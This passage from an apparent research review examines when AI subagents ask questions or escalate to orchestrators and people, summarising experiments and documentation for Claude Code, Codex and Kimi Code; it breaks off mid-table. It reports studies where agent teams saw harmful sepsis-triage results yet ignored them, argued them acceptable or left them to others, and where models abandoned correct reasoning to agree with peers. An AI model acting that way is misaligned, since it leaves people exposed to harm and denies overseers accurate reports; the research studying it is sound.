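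The percentages are relative to the average number of actions the same model took when it had full instructions. For a task that averaged ten actions, the information arrived at action 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

The agents couldn't ask questions in these runs. If they had chosen when to ask, early questions might have come mostly from the agents that understood the task best, or from tasks with obvious gaps. Comparing early and late questions would then have mixed the effect of timing with the ability to notice a gap. Forced delivery gives every agent the same correct information at the same point, whether or not it has noticed anything wrong.

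The results therefore measure the value of receiving the right information, which is probably higher than the value of being able to ask. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), nine models carried out computer tasks for simulated users who often left requirements out. Only 24 percent of the agents' 609 questions were about an omitted requirement. GPT-6 Astra succeeded less often when users put requests in their own words, and requiring it to ask a question wasn't enough to restore its success rate.

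### The commitment bound

Gulati and colleagues expected an answer to lose value as the agent commits more work to its assumptions. If $C(t)$ is the share of the work that the agent has already committed at time $t$, their bound is

$$\text{VoI}(t) \le \text{VoI}(0)\,(1 - C(t)).$$

If an answer would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points at the start of a task, it can add at most 10 points once the agent has committed three quarters of the work.

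The researchers predicted that answers about goals would lose value fastest, because the goal affects nearly every later action. They expected answers about inputs, such as which file to use, to lose value more slowly, since fewer steps depend on them and an agent can sometimes find the input by exploring. An agent may not notice a constraint until it breaks it, so a late answer could conflict with finished work.

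The bound assumes that agents can't undo committed actions. This is true of a sent email, but an agent can usually convert a file again. Gulati and colleagues also never measured $C(t)$, so their results test the predicted patterns and not the bound itself. They formally define $C(t)$ as the fraction of actions so far that depend on the missing information. If the goal is missing, that fraction could be 100 percent after a single action, which would make even a very early answer worthless. That isn't what they found. The bound makes more sense if $C(t)$ is a share of the whole job.

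### How quickly the value fell

The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs that succeeded at least once in three attempts, grouped by when the information arrived. The number of pairs is in brackets.

| Missing information | Known from start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool tasks** | | | | | | | |
| Goal (18) | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
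| Input (28) | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Constraint (23) | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Context (5) | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| **Office tasks** | | | | | | | |
| Goal (65) | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Input (50) | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| Constraint (15) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | | | |
| Goal (21) | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
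| Input (24) | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Constraint (31) | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
| Context (12) | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 75 |

The value of an answer declined most clearly for questions about goals in the tool tasks. An answer given 10 percent of the way through a task was almost as good as full instructions, but by 30 percent it had lost about three quarters of its value, and by 70 percent it had lost all of it. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, but without more detail the models produced JSON. Telling them "CSV" at the start fixed this. When they were told at the halfway point, two of three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90 percent all three had finished in the wrong format. The dinar problem is also about format, so a subagent that discovers it should probably ask before converting more prices.

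On the tool tasks, input answers that arrived at the 30 or 50 percent mark kept roughly an eighth of the benefit they had at the start. With these answers, 36 percent of pairs succeeded, compared with 33 percent when the input never arrived, a difference of about one pair out of 28. Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that input answers keep their value until about halfway is therefore true only in a weak sense on these tasks. Goal answers kept a quarter of their benefit at 30 percent and a tenth at 50 percent, so the figures don't really show that input answers lose value more slowly than goal answers.

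Only the software tasks show how the value of learning a constraint changes during a task. In the tool tasks, knowing the constraint from the start made no difference, and in the office tasks no agent succeeded. In the software tasks, a constraint supplied 90 percent of the way through still provided about half the benefit of knowing it from the start.

Some of the numbers are clearly noisy. In the software tasks, agents that never received missing context did better than agents that had it from the start. All 24 pairs succeeded when the input arrived at 10 percent, compared with 83 percent when it was in the original instructions. Gulati and colleagues suggest that a separate message may also be easier to notice than the same fact in a long prompt.

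Agents also waste more work when answers come late. In the tool tasks, 38 percent of the actions before the 10 percent mark didn't appear in the fully informed runs, and this share rose to 53 percent for actions before the 90 percent mark. In a ten-action task, that would be about 0.4 wasted actions by the 10 percent mark and 4.8 by the 90 percent mark. These are upper estimates, because some of the extra actions are useful exploration, such as listing the tables to find the one that holds the customer records. But exploring uses more tokens. In AM-Bench, where nobody answered questions, Huang and colleagues found that agents with ambiguous context used 181,000 tokens on average, compared with 107,000 for those with full instructions.

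Gulati and colleagues argue that these timing patterns come mostly from the tasks rather than the models. Rank correlations between the models' results were 0.78 to 0.87 on the office tasks and 0.34 to 0.67 across all tasks. But timing made almost no difference on the office tasks, so the high correlations there may only mean that every model found the same tasks hard.

### Whether late answers do harm

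The full results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that any type of answer that arrives after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Of the 22 scores for answers that arrive 70 or 90 percent of the way through a task, 12 are higher than the score without an answer, 4 are equal and 6 are lower. All eight scores on the software tasks are higher.

The six lower scores are also weak evidence of harm. The largest drop, from 60 to 40 percent, is a difference of one pair out of five. Across the three groups of tasks, weighted by number of pairs, about 29 percent of pairs succeeded with a goal answer at the 90 percent mark, compared with 24 percent without one. For inputs, the figures are 35 and 33 percent.

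The results suggest that late answers usually have a small benefit or none, though they can do harm in individual cases. When agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures had to be in thousands, some introduced rounding errors while converting their earlier work. The paper's significance tests detected a benefit only for goals and constraints, up to the 30 percent mark, and when the missing information was essential. With so few pairs, the tests could easily have missed a real benefit later in the task.

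A second experiment found much larger benefits from late information. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents during 165 web tasks with a message they needed to succeed. The table shows how the percentage of tasks completed varied with when the message arrived.

| Model | No message | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 47 | 56 | 55 | 57 |
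| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 47 | 44 | 41 | 42 |
| Qwen3 | 7 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 28 |

A message that supplied missing information 60 percent of the way through a task turned failure into success on 27 to 70 tasks, depending on the model, and success into failure on only 1 to 5. Most of the improvement came within ten actions of the message, and the agents could make up to 30 model calls per task, so they often had time to recover.

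They also had to correct finished work. In one task, an agent comparing walking and driving times learned that the trip started somewhere else. In the failed run, it acknowledged the change but reported times for the old route. Similarly, if the orchestrator tells the price-list copy to switch to thousandths near the end, the copy has to reconvert its finished prices as well as convert the remaining ones.

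Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models do worse when the message comes later, but part of the evidence looks like a copying error. Claude Haiku 4.5's score falls from 44 percent to 24 percent, but from the 40 percent mark of the task onwards, its results are identical to DeepSeek-V3.1's on every website. At the 60 percent mark, both scores are listed as 28 percent. When the paper's main experiment added information at that point, Haiku scored 38 percent and DeepSeek 30 percent, so the duplicated figures probably belong to DeepSeek.

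### When the models chose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions, 100 per model, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on office tasks with missing information and could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 of its sessions, and its first question came 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude asked in 23, on average at the halfway point, and never more than once per session. Gemini never asked. The paper describes the sessions as unscripted, but the prompt warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it.

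The paper concludes that no model asked at the best time. For goals, 43 percent is very late by the standard of the tool tasks. But these were office tasks, where the timing of a goal answer made no measurable difference, and 43 percent is within the paper's window for inputs. The paper also calls GPT-5.2 an over-asker, which seems harsh because every task had something missing. Still, asking more didn't lead to more success. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3 percent of sessions and Claude in 11 percent.

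Newer models seem to ask earlier. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 31 optimization problems from paid consulting projects. A simulated client answered questions throughout. Depending on the model, agents asked 87 to 98 percent of their questions before writing any code to solve the problem. That is a better time to ask about goals, though it can't be compared directly with timings given as a percentage of the run.

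These agents rarely asked again once they had started coding, although their later questions were often useful. When Hy4 Preview had a complete solution that hadn't yet passed its own checks, 71 percent of its questions helped fix a confirmed problem, compared with 11 to 37 percent of questions asked before coding, depending on the model. This suggests that a subagent should ask again when its results look wrong. It doesn't mean agents should save their questions for later, because late questions often follow a specific failure, whereas many early ones are routine requests for rules.

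Models still differ in how readily they ask questions. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), a test of long coding sessions, Claude Opus 5 asked often, while GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes started implementing even when prompted to ask.

### The cost to the person who answers

If the orchestrator has to pass a question on to a human, the best time for the agent to ask may be a bad time to interrupt the person. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey studied 16 people as they edited documents, summarized videos or searched the web. A full-screen window interrupted them with a news story, and they had to choose a headline for it. The window appeared between two parts of the task, in the middle of a part, or at a random time.

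People reported 56 percent more annoyance and 49 percent more frustration when the interruption came in the middle than at a natural break. But its timing did not significantly affect how long they took to finish their work or return to it. The researchers measured the return time only to the nearest second, so they could have missed small delays.

Mark, Gudith and Klocke, in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), had 48 people answer emails as a human resources manager while a supervisor contacted them about every two minutes. Not counting the interruptions, people finished in about 20.5 minutes, compared with 22.8 when nobody interrupted them. They made no more errors, although their emails were slightly shorter. But their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and it made no difference whether the questions were about the work they were doing. Gulati and colleagues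 cite this study as evidence that poorly timed interruptions are harmful, but it didn't vary the timing.

So frequent questions can be hard on people even if their work doesn't visibly suffer. Neither study measured how good the answers to the interruptions were, which matters most to a waiting subagent. An orchestrator could hold minor questions until the person reaches a natural break, but immediately pass on a question about the goal if the subagent would otherwise keep working from a guess.

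### From single agents to subagents

The forced-delivery results come from models released in late 2025, and newer models may be better at repairing their work after a late answer. All 84 tasks come from LHAW, so other kinds of work could have different curves.

More importantly for delegation, every agent in these experiments worked alone. If the price-list copy waits ten actions before asking about the format, the invoice and payment copies may each take ten actions that also depend on the format. The team could then have to redo thirty actions instead of ten. So answers about decisions that siblings share probably lose value faster than the single-agent results suggest.

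In Gulati and colleagues' tasks, the information was missing from the start, so an agent could in principle have asked for it immediately. A subagent converting prices can't ask about the dinar until it finds a price in dinars. The orchestrator can help it ask sooner by telling it to list every currency before it converts any prices.

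## Experiments: agents that ask or alert other agents

Most agents in the previous experiments could only question simulated humans, whereas a subagent normally asks another model. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested subagents that could stop mid-task and ask the orchestrator to change their instructions.

### Questions from a subagent to its orchestrator

In this system, the orchestrator gives each subagent a brief containing a goal, some background, a set of tools and a maximum number of steps. A subagent that meets an obstacle it can't get past alone can pause and message the orchestrator. It describes its progress, requests a change, and includes the tool outputs that support the request. The orchestrator can then revise the brief or end the subtask. If it revises the brief, the same subagent continues with its full history.

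The table compares this system with AOrchestra, whose orchestrator can change course only after a subagent has finished. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed by AOrchestra, then by the system with mid-task questions.

| Subagent model | Web research (GAIA) | Assistant tasks that change (GAIA2) | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.0, 71.5 | 39.8, 47.7 | 65, 71 |
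| Gemini-3-Flash | 76.4, 78.2 | 39.8, 53.9 | 76, 77 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.2, 77.6 | 43.0, 55.5 | 71, 79 |

Questions helped most consistently on GAIA2, where a reply to an email can change what the agent should do next. With Gemini-3-Flash, the gains on the other two sets were one or two points, which is probably noise.

The two systems may differ in other ways, so a second comparison is more informative. Feng and colleagues kept their own system but replaced the subagents' requests with fixed rules, under which the orchestrator stepped in either when a subagent finished or hit an error, or after every 5, 10 or 20 steps. In one test, which removed a tool at a random point, subagents that could ask recovered in 92 percent of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. More frequent check-ins also improved recovery, but they cost more, and on GAIA2 they could interrupt useful work and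 lower overall success. The error-based rule worked poorly for problems that produced no explicit error, and the dinar prices would be such a problem.

A missing tool is hard to overlook, though. A subagent that truncates 4.125 dinars gets no sign that anything is wrong, so the 92 percent probably reflects how well the orchestrator repairs a known problem more than how often subagents notice one.

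Feng and colleagues also calculate a bound for runs in which the subagent can't ask questions mid-task. Suppose a problem is equally likely to appear at any step of a run of $H$ steps, and the orchestrator has to respond within $\delta$ steps. The chance that the run ends in time for it to respond is at most $\delta/H$, which is 10 percent for a 30-step run and a 3-step window. Being able to ask before finishing therefore matters more on longer subtasks.

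In the configuration for which the researchers broke down costs, the questions saved more than they cost. On GAIA2, messages made up 9 percent of the total cost, but the total was 40 percent lower than AOrchestra's, mainly because subagents did less work. On GAIA, messages made up about 35 percent, and the total was 11 percent lower than AOrchestra's.

A question's usefulness also depends on what the orchestrator can change in response. When the orchestrator could not change a subagent's task, success on GAIA2 fell by 10.2 points. Preventing it from changing the background information, the tools or the step limit instead lowered success by 6.3 to 7.8 points. Of the three parts of the message, the supporting evidence mattered most. This fits the earlier argument that an overseer can judge a request well only if the message describes what was unexpected.

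Even with this channel, subagents can ask late. In one example, a subagent needed the population of Greenland that Wikipedia listed on January 1, 2021, but had tools only for searching and reading current pages. It made 26 attempts before asking for access to older versions. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and explained how to query the page history, and the subagent found the figure on its next action.

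Subagents' requests can also improve the orchestrator's later briefs. Feng and colleagues trained a small orchestrator on its subagents' requests, leaving out those that the orchestrator's decisions hadn't caused, such as requests made after the user changed their mind. It completed 49.2 percent of GAIA2 tasks, compared with 46.1 percent when trained only on final results.

The published algorithm runs one subagent at a time, so questions never queue. The experiments varied who starts a conversation, but not how long the orchestrator takes to reply or how many resources a question uses, so they can't show what the escalation threshold should be when the orchestrator is busy.

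### A messaging tool that didn't improve results

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from letting agents message each other while they worked. Each team had to rebuild programs, 200 in all, using only the documentation and a copy they could run but not read. An orchestrator divided the work among up to five subagents. Normally, a subagent could reach the orchestrator only by returning its final report. In some runs, every agent also had a tool for messaging any other agent that was still working.

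Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol with detailed instructions sent about 17 messages per task, 84 percent of them to the orchestrator. These messages contained interim findings, proposed interfaces, failed checks and questions. The orchestrator sent back about one message for every seven it received. Scores didn't change measurably for Sol or for the mid-sized model, Terra. Teams of the smallest model, Luna, lost 4.4 to 7.1 points from their normal score of about 40.

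Samway and colleagues explain that most messages were status reports to an orchestrator that would receive each subagent's results anyway. In Feng and colleagues' system, a subagent stopped and requested a specific change, and the orchestrator had to decide what to do. The difference in tasks probably mattered too. A subagent rebuilding a program can often answer its own question by running the original, but a subagent can't give itself a tool it lacks.

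In teams with minimal instructions and no messaging tool, orchestrators that kept working alongside their subagents often used partial results or ended the task before the subagents had finished. Their teams scored about 6 points lower than teams whose orchestrator waited.

Communication seems to matter more when agents' actions depend on one another. In *AgentWorld* (2026), some agents received a shared plan written by humans but couldn't send messages. When the plan's assumptions failed, they could get stuck waiting for steps that depended on other agents. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), removing communication from teams reduced coordination more than removing memory or reasoning did, with each of two models.

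More capable models also use such channels more. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) reports this pattern among 13 models that had access to a message board but weren't told to use it. In Samway and colleagues' teams, Sol wrote 3.4 times as much text as Luna under minimal instructions, yet its messages didn't raise its score. So a developer can't judge whether a channel is useful by how much agents use it.

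### What a message needs to contain

An agent can report its doubts accurately without telling the recipient anything useful. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly estimates a 50 percent chance of a match, whatever it has seen. The agents can find out whether the connectors match by exchanging the types, but not by exchanging their estimates. In a fuller version with 60 combinations of orders and products, combining the agents' estimates gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the specifications gave 60.

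A subagent should therefore escalate both its doubt and the fact that caused it. The orchestrator can combine "one price is 4.125 dinars" with what it knows about Kuwait, but it can do very little with "I'm 60 percent sure the brief is right" alone.

Chu and Shen also tested when asking is better than sending everything in advance. One agent held a table of yes-or-no answers, and another knew which entry the team needed. Sending a table of $K$ entries takes on the order of $K$ bits. Asking takes about $\log_2 K$ bits for the question and one for the reply, or 11 bits for a table of 1,024 entries. When delivered messages were limited to 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly if they asked first, and 74 if the table holder sent as many entries as would fit.

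Encoding the table compactly removed the advantage of asking for tables of up to 64 entries. With 1,024 entries, the encoded table fitted within a larger limit of 256 tokens, but the bigger Qwen model found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when it asked, or when it had more room to reason about the table. A detailed brief can similarly replace questions, but the subagent still has to find the relevant line.

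A third model, Gemma-4-E4B, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 answers right with the asking procedure and 37 without it.

### A separate model that asks the questions

If workers don't ask, another model can read their messages and ask for them. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a module, AgentAsk, after studying 824 logs from multi-agent systems. Annotators examined each message that one agent passed to another and sorted the errors into four types:

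| Type of error | Share | How it could appear in the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted content | 36.8% | A report gives a price as 412 when the original was 4.125 |
| Missing data | 29.1% | A report gives amounts without their unit |
| Drifting references | 27.3% | Two copies use "amount" for different quantities |
| Capability gaps | 6.8% | A copy without payment records has to check refunds |

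AgentAsk inspects each message before the next agent uses it and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask, and what to say. The module runs on a small 4-billion-parameter model, which first learned to imitate a stronger model's decisions and then improved through reinforcement learning.

During that second stage, a question earns a point if no further clarification is needed and loses a point if it is. Another term penalizes frequent questions:

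$$r^{\text{par}} = -\lambda\max(c-1,0).$$

Here $c$ is the number of recent questions. The first question therefore carries no penalty, and each further one carries a penalty of $\lambda$. The module also receives a small bonus for correct formatting and a reward if the team completes the task.

If we ignore those last two rewards, a first question is worth asking when it has more than an even chance of settling the matter. Each further question needs a chance of at least $1/2 + \lambda/(2\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the one-point reward or penalty. The reward that Trinh and colleagues used on HiL-Bench made a question worthwhile at a 25 percent chance or less, so AgentAsk's training favors asking less often.

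Lin and colleagues added the module to four existing multi-agent systems, whose workers all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows average scores across the four systems, in percent.

| Benchmark | No module | AgentAsk | GPT-5 as the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.4 | 94.5 | 95.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 51.2 | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 82.4 | 86.4 | 87.9 |
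| Programming (HumanEval) | 91.3 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 79.2 | 83.5 | 84.9 |

AgentAsk's own average gains were 3.29 to 3.45 points. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 4.69 percent for AgentAsk, with less than 10 percent extra delay and cost, but the 4.69 figure is the average gain in one system with GPT-5 as the module. In a test on school mathematics, AgentAsk added 8 percent to the delay and 4.9 percent to the cost, while GPT-5 added 29 and 34 percent.

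The same test also used GPT-4o-mini as the module, so the same model asked the questions and did the work. Accuracy rose by 1.36 points, compared with 1.84 with GPT-5 as the module. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from having a second instance read the message and ask about it, which didn't require a stronger model. This is encouraging for teams made up of copies of one model.

Penalizing repeated questions also seems to have helped accuracy. In one of the four systems, removing the penalty lowered the MBPP score from 83.6 to 81.3 and increased the delay. When training rewarded only the final result, the score was 79.7, barely above the 79.0 without any module.

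AgentAsk settled 82.5 percent of missing-data errors with one question, but only 49.5 percent of capability gaps. An error counts as settled if the module doesn't need to ask again, so these rates don't directly measure whether the answer was right.

Because an outside module generates the questions, these results don't show that a worker would notice the same problems. The module also depends on what the worker writes. If the price-list copy reports only that it has converted every price, nothing in the message suggests that some were in dinars.

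### Problems that nobody raises

When copies of a model share responsibility for a result, each may leave a problem to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by comparing single agents with teams of nine, all running on the same Claude model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another.

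In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below \$1,000 per patient. Treatment cost \$4,000 and discharge \$500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would still cost \$1,445 per patient. In the other task, a news recommender had to avoid misinformation and attract an impossible number of views.

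The safety score for the first task was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored about 59 points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. It was therefore hard to predict how a model would behave in a team from how it behaved alone or in a team on a different task.

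Another language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen harmful results, or tried to fix them. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than single agents, even though a team was counted if just one of its nine agents did so. Agents that did see a problem sometimes ignored it, argued that it was acceptable, or said that someone else should fix it.

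These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the average gap on the sepsis task, but only 16 percent on the news task, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a well-supported explanation for the sepsis gap and a weak one for the news gap, although Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned only the team structures and merely observed the behaviors.

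They then tried several remedies. The table shows how many points each added to the average safety score of an ordinary team. The last row gives the advantage of a single agent.

| Change to the team | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety specification from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
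| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the coders, who was responsible for the whole program and could edit any file. Having a safety lead was enough to close the average gap on the sepsis task. On the news task, it had almost no effect alone, and even the combination closed only about two thirds of the gap. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the sepsis program, and seems to have worked by making their individual decisions more cautious. A higher score reflects a more cautious trade-off but doesn't necessarily mean the program is better, since treating every patient would score 100 percent.

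Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help on either task, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety didn't close the gap either. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams scored lower on ethics than a single agent, but teams with a designated ethics lead scored higher than the single agent.

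One remedy that failed on the sepsis task was an escalation rule requiring coders to report any safety concern to the manager. A coder who has tested only one module may have no concern to report, so the rule can work only if someone looks for problems. The manager also could not edit files, whereas the safety lead could fix a problem directly. Naming a safety lead gives one subagent advance permission to depart from the usual division of work.

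Agents may also keep quiet because others seem to agree. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested models by showing them a wrong answer supported by simulated colleagues. With two colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100 to 43 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never conformed. In one condition, 68 percent of the reasoning was valid but only 23 percent of the final answers were correct, so models sometimes worked out the right answer and then gave a wrong one. Colleagues from the same model family had a stronger effect than a mixed group. Despite its title, the study measured conformity, and its models had no opportunity to raise an alarm.

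The experiments with teams differ in what prompts an agent to send a message. Feng and colleagues' subagents asked when they were stuck, and the answers helped. Samway and colleagues' subagents could write at any time, but mostly sent the orchestrator news it didn't need. Srinivasan and colleagues' coders were required to report problems, but often hadn't looked for them. In the billing job, all three copies could finish without getting stuck, so they might not mention the dinar even if they had a channel and a rule about using it. The orchestrator should also assign one copy to run real prices in every currency through the combined system, and allow it to fix what it finds.

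## Observation: escalation in deployed systems and recorded failures

In most of the experiments, researchers planted the problems and chose how agents could ask about them. In commercial products, problems arise unplanned, and developers decide which channels a subagent has for reporting them. The products' documentation describes these channels, and studies of logs show what happened when the work went wrong.

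### Channels in Claude Code

A Claude Code subagent can message its orchestrator in the middle of a task, but it may not have the address. Subagents run in the background by default, and according to Anthropic's documentation they keep a tool called SendMessage, which can reach the main conversation under the name "main". A subagent gets that address from a list of agents in its starting context, and Claude Code adds the list only if at least one other agent has a name. If the orchestrator in the billing job launched three copies without naming them, none would receive the list. Named subagents can also message one another, whereas subagents usually communicate only with the orchestrator.

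The final report is a more dependable channel, because the orchestrator can answer a question in it by resuming the subagent. This doesn't work for two built-in types, Explore and Plan, which run only once. If one of them returns a question, the orchestrator has to brief a new subagent.

The orchestrator can also stop a running subagent and resume it later with a message. In the billing job, it could stop the invoice and payment copies while it decides on the price format, so they don't write more code that assumes hundredths.

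Unlike other subagents, a fork can normally ask the user questions, because it receives all of its parent's tools. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, these questions stay open by default until the user answers. The first version of the Electric Elves followed the same policy and left people sitting in meeting rooms, though here other subagents can keep working. Anthropic also lets developers who build their own agents shut down a waiting process and resume it when the answer arrives, so a long wait doesn't have to tie up a computer.

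Permission checks force some escalations whether or not the subagent has doubts. These checks reach a person less often than they used to, because on several subscription plans Claude Code now starts in a mode where a classifier decides most of them. They depend mainly on the type of action, so deleting a database might trigger one, but an ordinary file edit that truncates dinar prices probably wouldn't.

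Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams, an experimental alternative that users have to switch on. Each teammate is a full Claude Code session that can message the orchestrator or any other teammate at any time. Each message goes to a single recipient, so an orchestrator changing the price format for three teammates has to write three messages.

If the orchestrator is in planning mode when it launches a teammate, the teammate must submit a plan for approval before it edits anything. Claude Code approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the orchestrator reviewing it, so the request doesn't work as an escalation. A teammate that mentions the dinar only in its plan could get approval without the orchestrator ever considering the problem. It should raise the problem in an ordinary message instead.

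Anthropic's rules also limit what an answer can authorize. A subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal instructions, including corrections partway through a task. But if the user denies a teammate permission for an action, the teammate can't get around this by passing the action to another teammate. The orchestrator receives a subagent's report under a header that marks any instructions inside as having no authority from the user, so "We must switch to thousandths" is a claim for the orchestrator to assess.

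Developers who don't want to rely on a model's judgement can attach a script that runs whenever a teammate marks a task as complete. The script can block the completion and send feedback, for example if the teammate didn't list its unexpected findings.

### Channels in Codex and Kimi Code

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot's Kimi Code handle several subagents at once. In Codex, the orchestrator keeps working after it delegates, exchanges messages with its subagents and receives each result separately. A Codex subagent can therefore ask a question while the orchestrator is still free to answer.

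According to OpenAI's documentation, when a Codex subagent needs permission in an interactive session, the request appears on the user's screen, labelled with its source, even if the user is looking at a different agent. In an automated run, where there may be no way to show a request, the action fails and the orchestrator receives the error.

OpenAI gives developers tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents. In another of its developer interfaces, subagents have the same model and tools as the orchestrator, so they are copies in the sense used here.

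Of the three arrangements, Kimi Code's AgentSwarm mode is the worst for handling subagents' questions. It starts a batch of subagents from a shared template, and the orchestrator waits until the entire batch has finished. If one subagent returns early with a warning, the orchestrator can't act on it while the others are still running.

The products also delegate at different points. In Li and colleagues' runs, the first subagent typically started 4 percent of the way through for Codex, 22 percent for Claude Code and 26 percent for Kimi Code. Codex can launch a subagent before it has planned the rest of the job, so its early briefs probably rest on less information and leave the subagent with more to ask about. Kimi Code explores for longer before it writes its briefs, which should reduce surprises, but its orchestrator is unavailable when one occurs.

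### Results with and without parallel subagents

Li and colleagues ran 354 programming tasks in each of three products, using GPT-5.4 in Codex, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and Kimi K3 in Kimi Code. They ran each task once with parallel subagents available and once without, for 2,124 runs in total. In Claude Code they tested dynamic workflows, in which the orchestrator writes a script that launches subagents in stages, so those results don't directly cover ordinary subagents or agent teams.

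Token use was 1.41 to 3.31 times as high with subagents available as without them, depending on the product. Working in parallel didn't usually save time either. Across five benchmarks, mean run times were longer with subagents in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Of the 366 cases that a product solved both with and without subagents, it finished faster with them in 28 percent.

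The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the benchmark with the smallest tasks and the one with the largest.

| Product | Single bug fixes, no subagents | Single bug fixes, subagents | Longest projects, no subagents | Longest projects, subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71.0 | 71.0 | 21.4 | 25.0 |
| Claude Code | 83.0 | 59.0 | 7.1 | 21.4 |
| Kimi Code | 77.0 | 59.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

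In both Claude Code and Codex, subagents did considerable harm on small bug fixes and may have helped on long projects. The second result is much less certain, because there were only 28 long projects and each product attempted them once with subagents and once without. The gain was four projects for Claude Code and one for Codex.

On the hardest long projects, the orchestrators also managed many subagents at once, with an average peak of 37 in Kimi Code and 25 in Claude Code. In the earlier queue example, an orchestrator could support at most 30 subagents if each escalated a third of its surprises. The rates were invented, but the comparison suggests that teams of this size could overload an orchestrator that tried to answer every escalation.

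### The seqtk run

In one Kimi Code run, the orchestrator lost work that its subagents had already done. The task was to rebuild seqtk, a command-line program for processing biological sequences, within 40 minutes. The orchestrator wrote the shared code first. After 17.5 minutes, it divided 22 commands among 20 subagents, which all started within 11 seconds of one another.

The orchestrator then waited for the whole batch. It assumed that subagents could run for up to two hours, three times the length of the entire task. Two subagents reported finishing, at 22.3 and 26.7 minutes, but the orchestrator took no further action. At the deadline, the system aborted the other 18, five of which had written source files for their commands.

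The resulting program built successfully but passed only 92 of 440 tests. The subagent responsible for "seq", one of the program's main commands, never wrote the code for it, so the program rejected the command as unrecognized. Nobody had combined the finished parts or tested the result.

A question from a subagent would have made no difference here, since the orchestrator wasn't reading messages. The orchestrator needed a limit on how long it waited, like the five minutes Friday allowed its user. If it had stopped waiting at 30 minutes, it would have had ten minutes to collect the finished commands and write the most important missing ones.

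### How many failures a question could have prevented

Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs in which subagents were available and compared each with the same product's run without them. They found 804 coordination problems across 650 runs. Two people labelled each run independently and agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77).

The researchers didn't estimate how many of these problems an escalation could have prevented, so the last column below is a rough judgement based on their descriptions.

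| Problem | Instances | Share | Could a message from a subagent have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete brief | 23 | 2.9% | Often |
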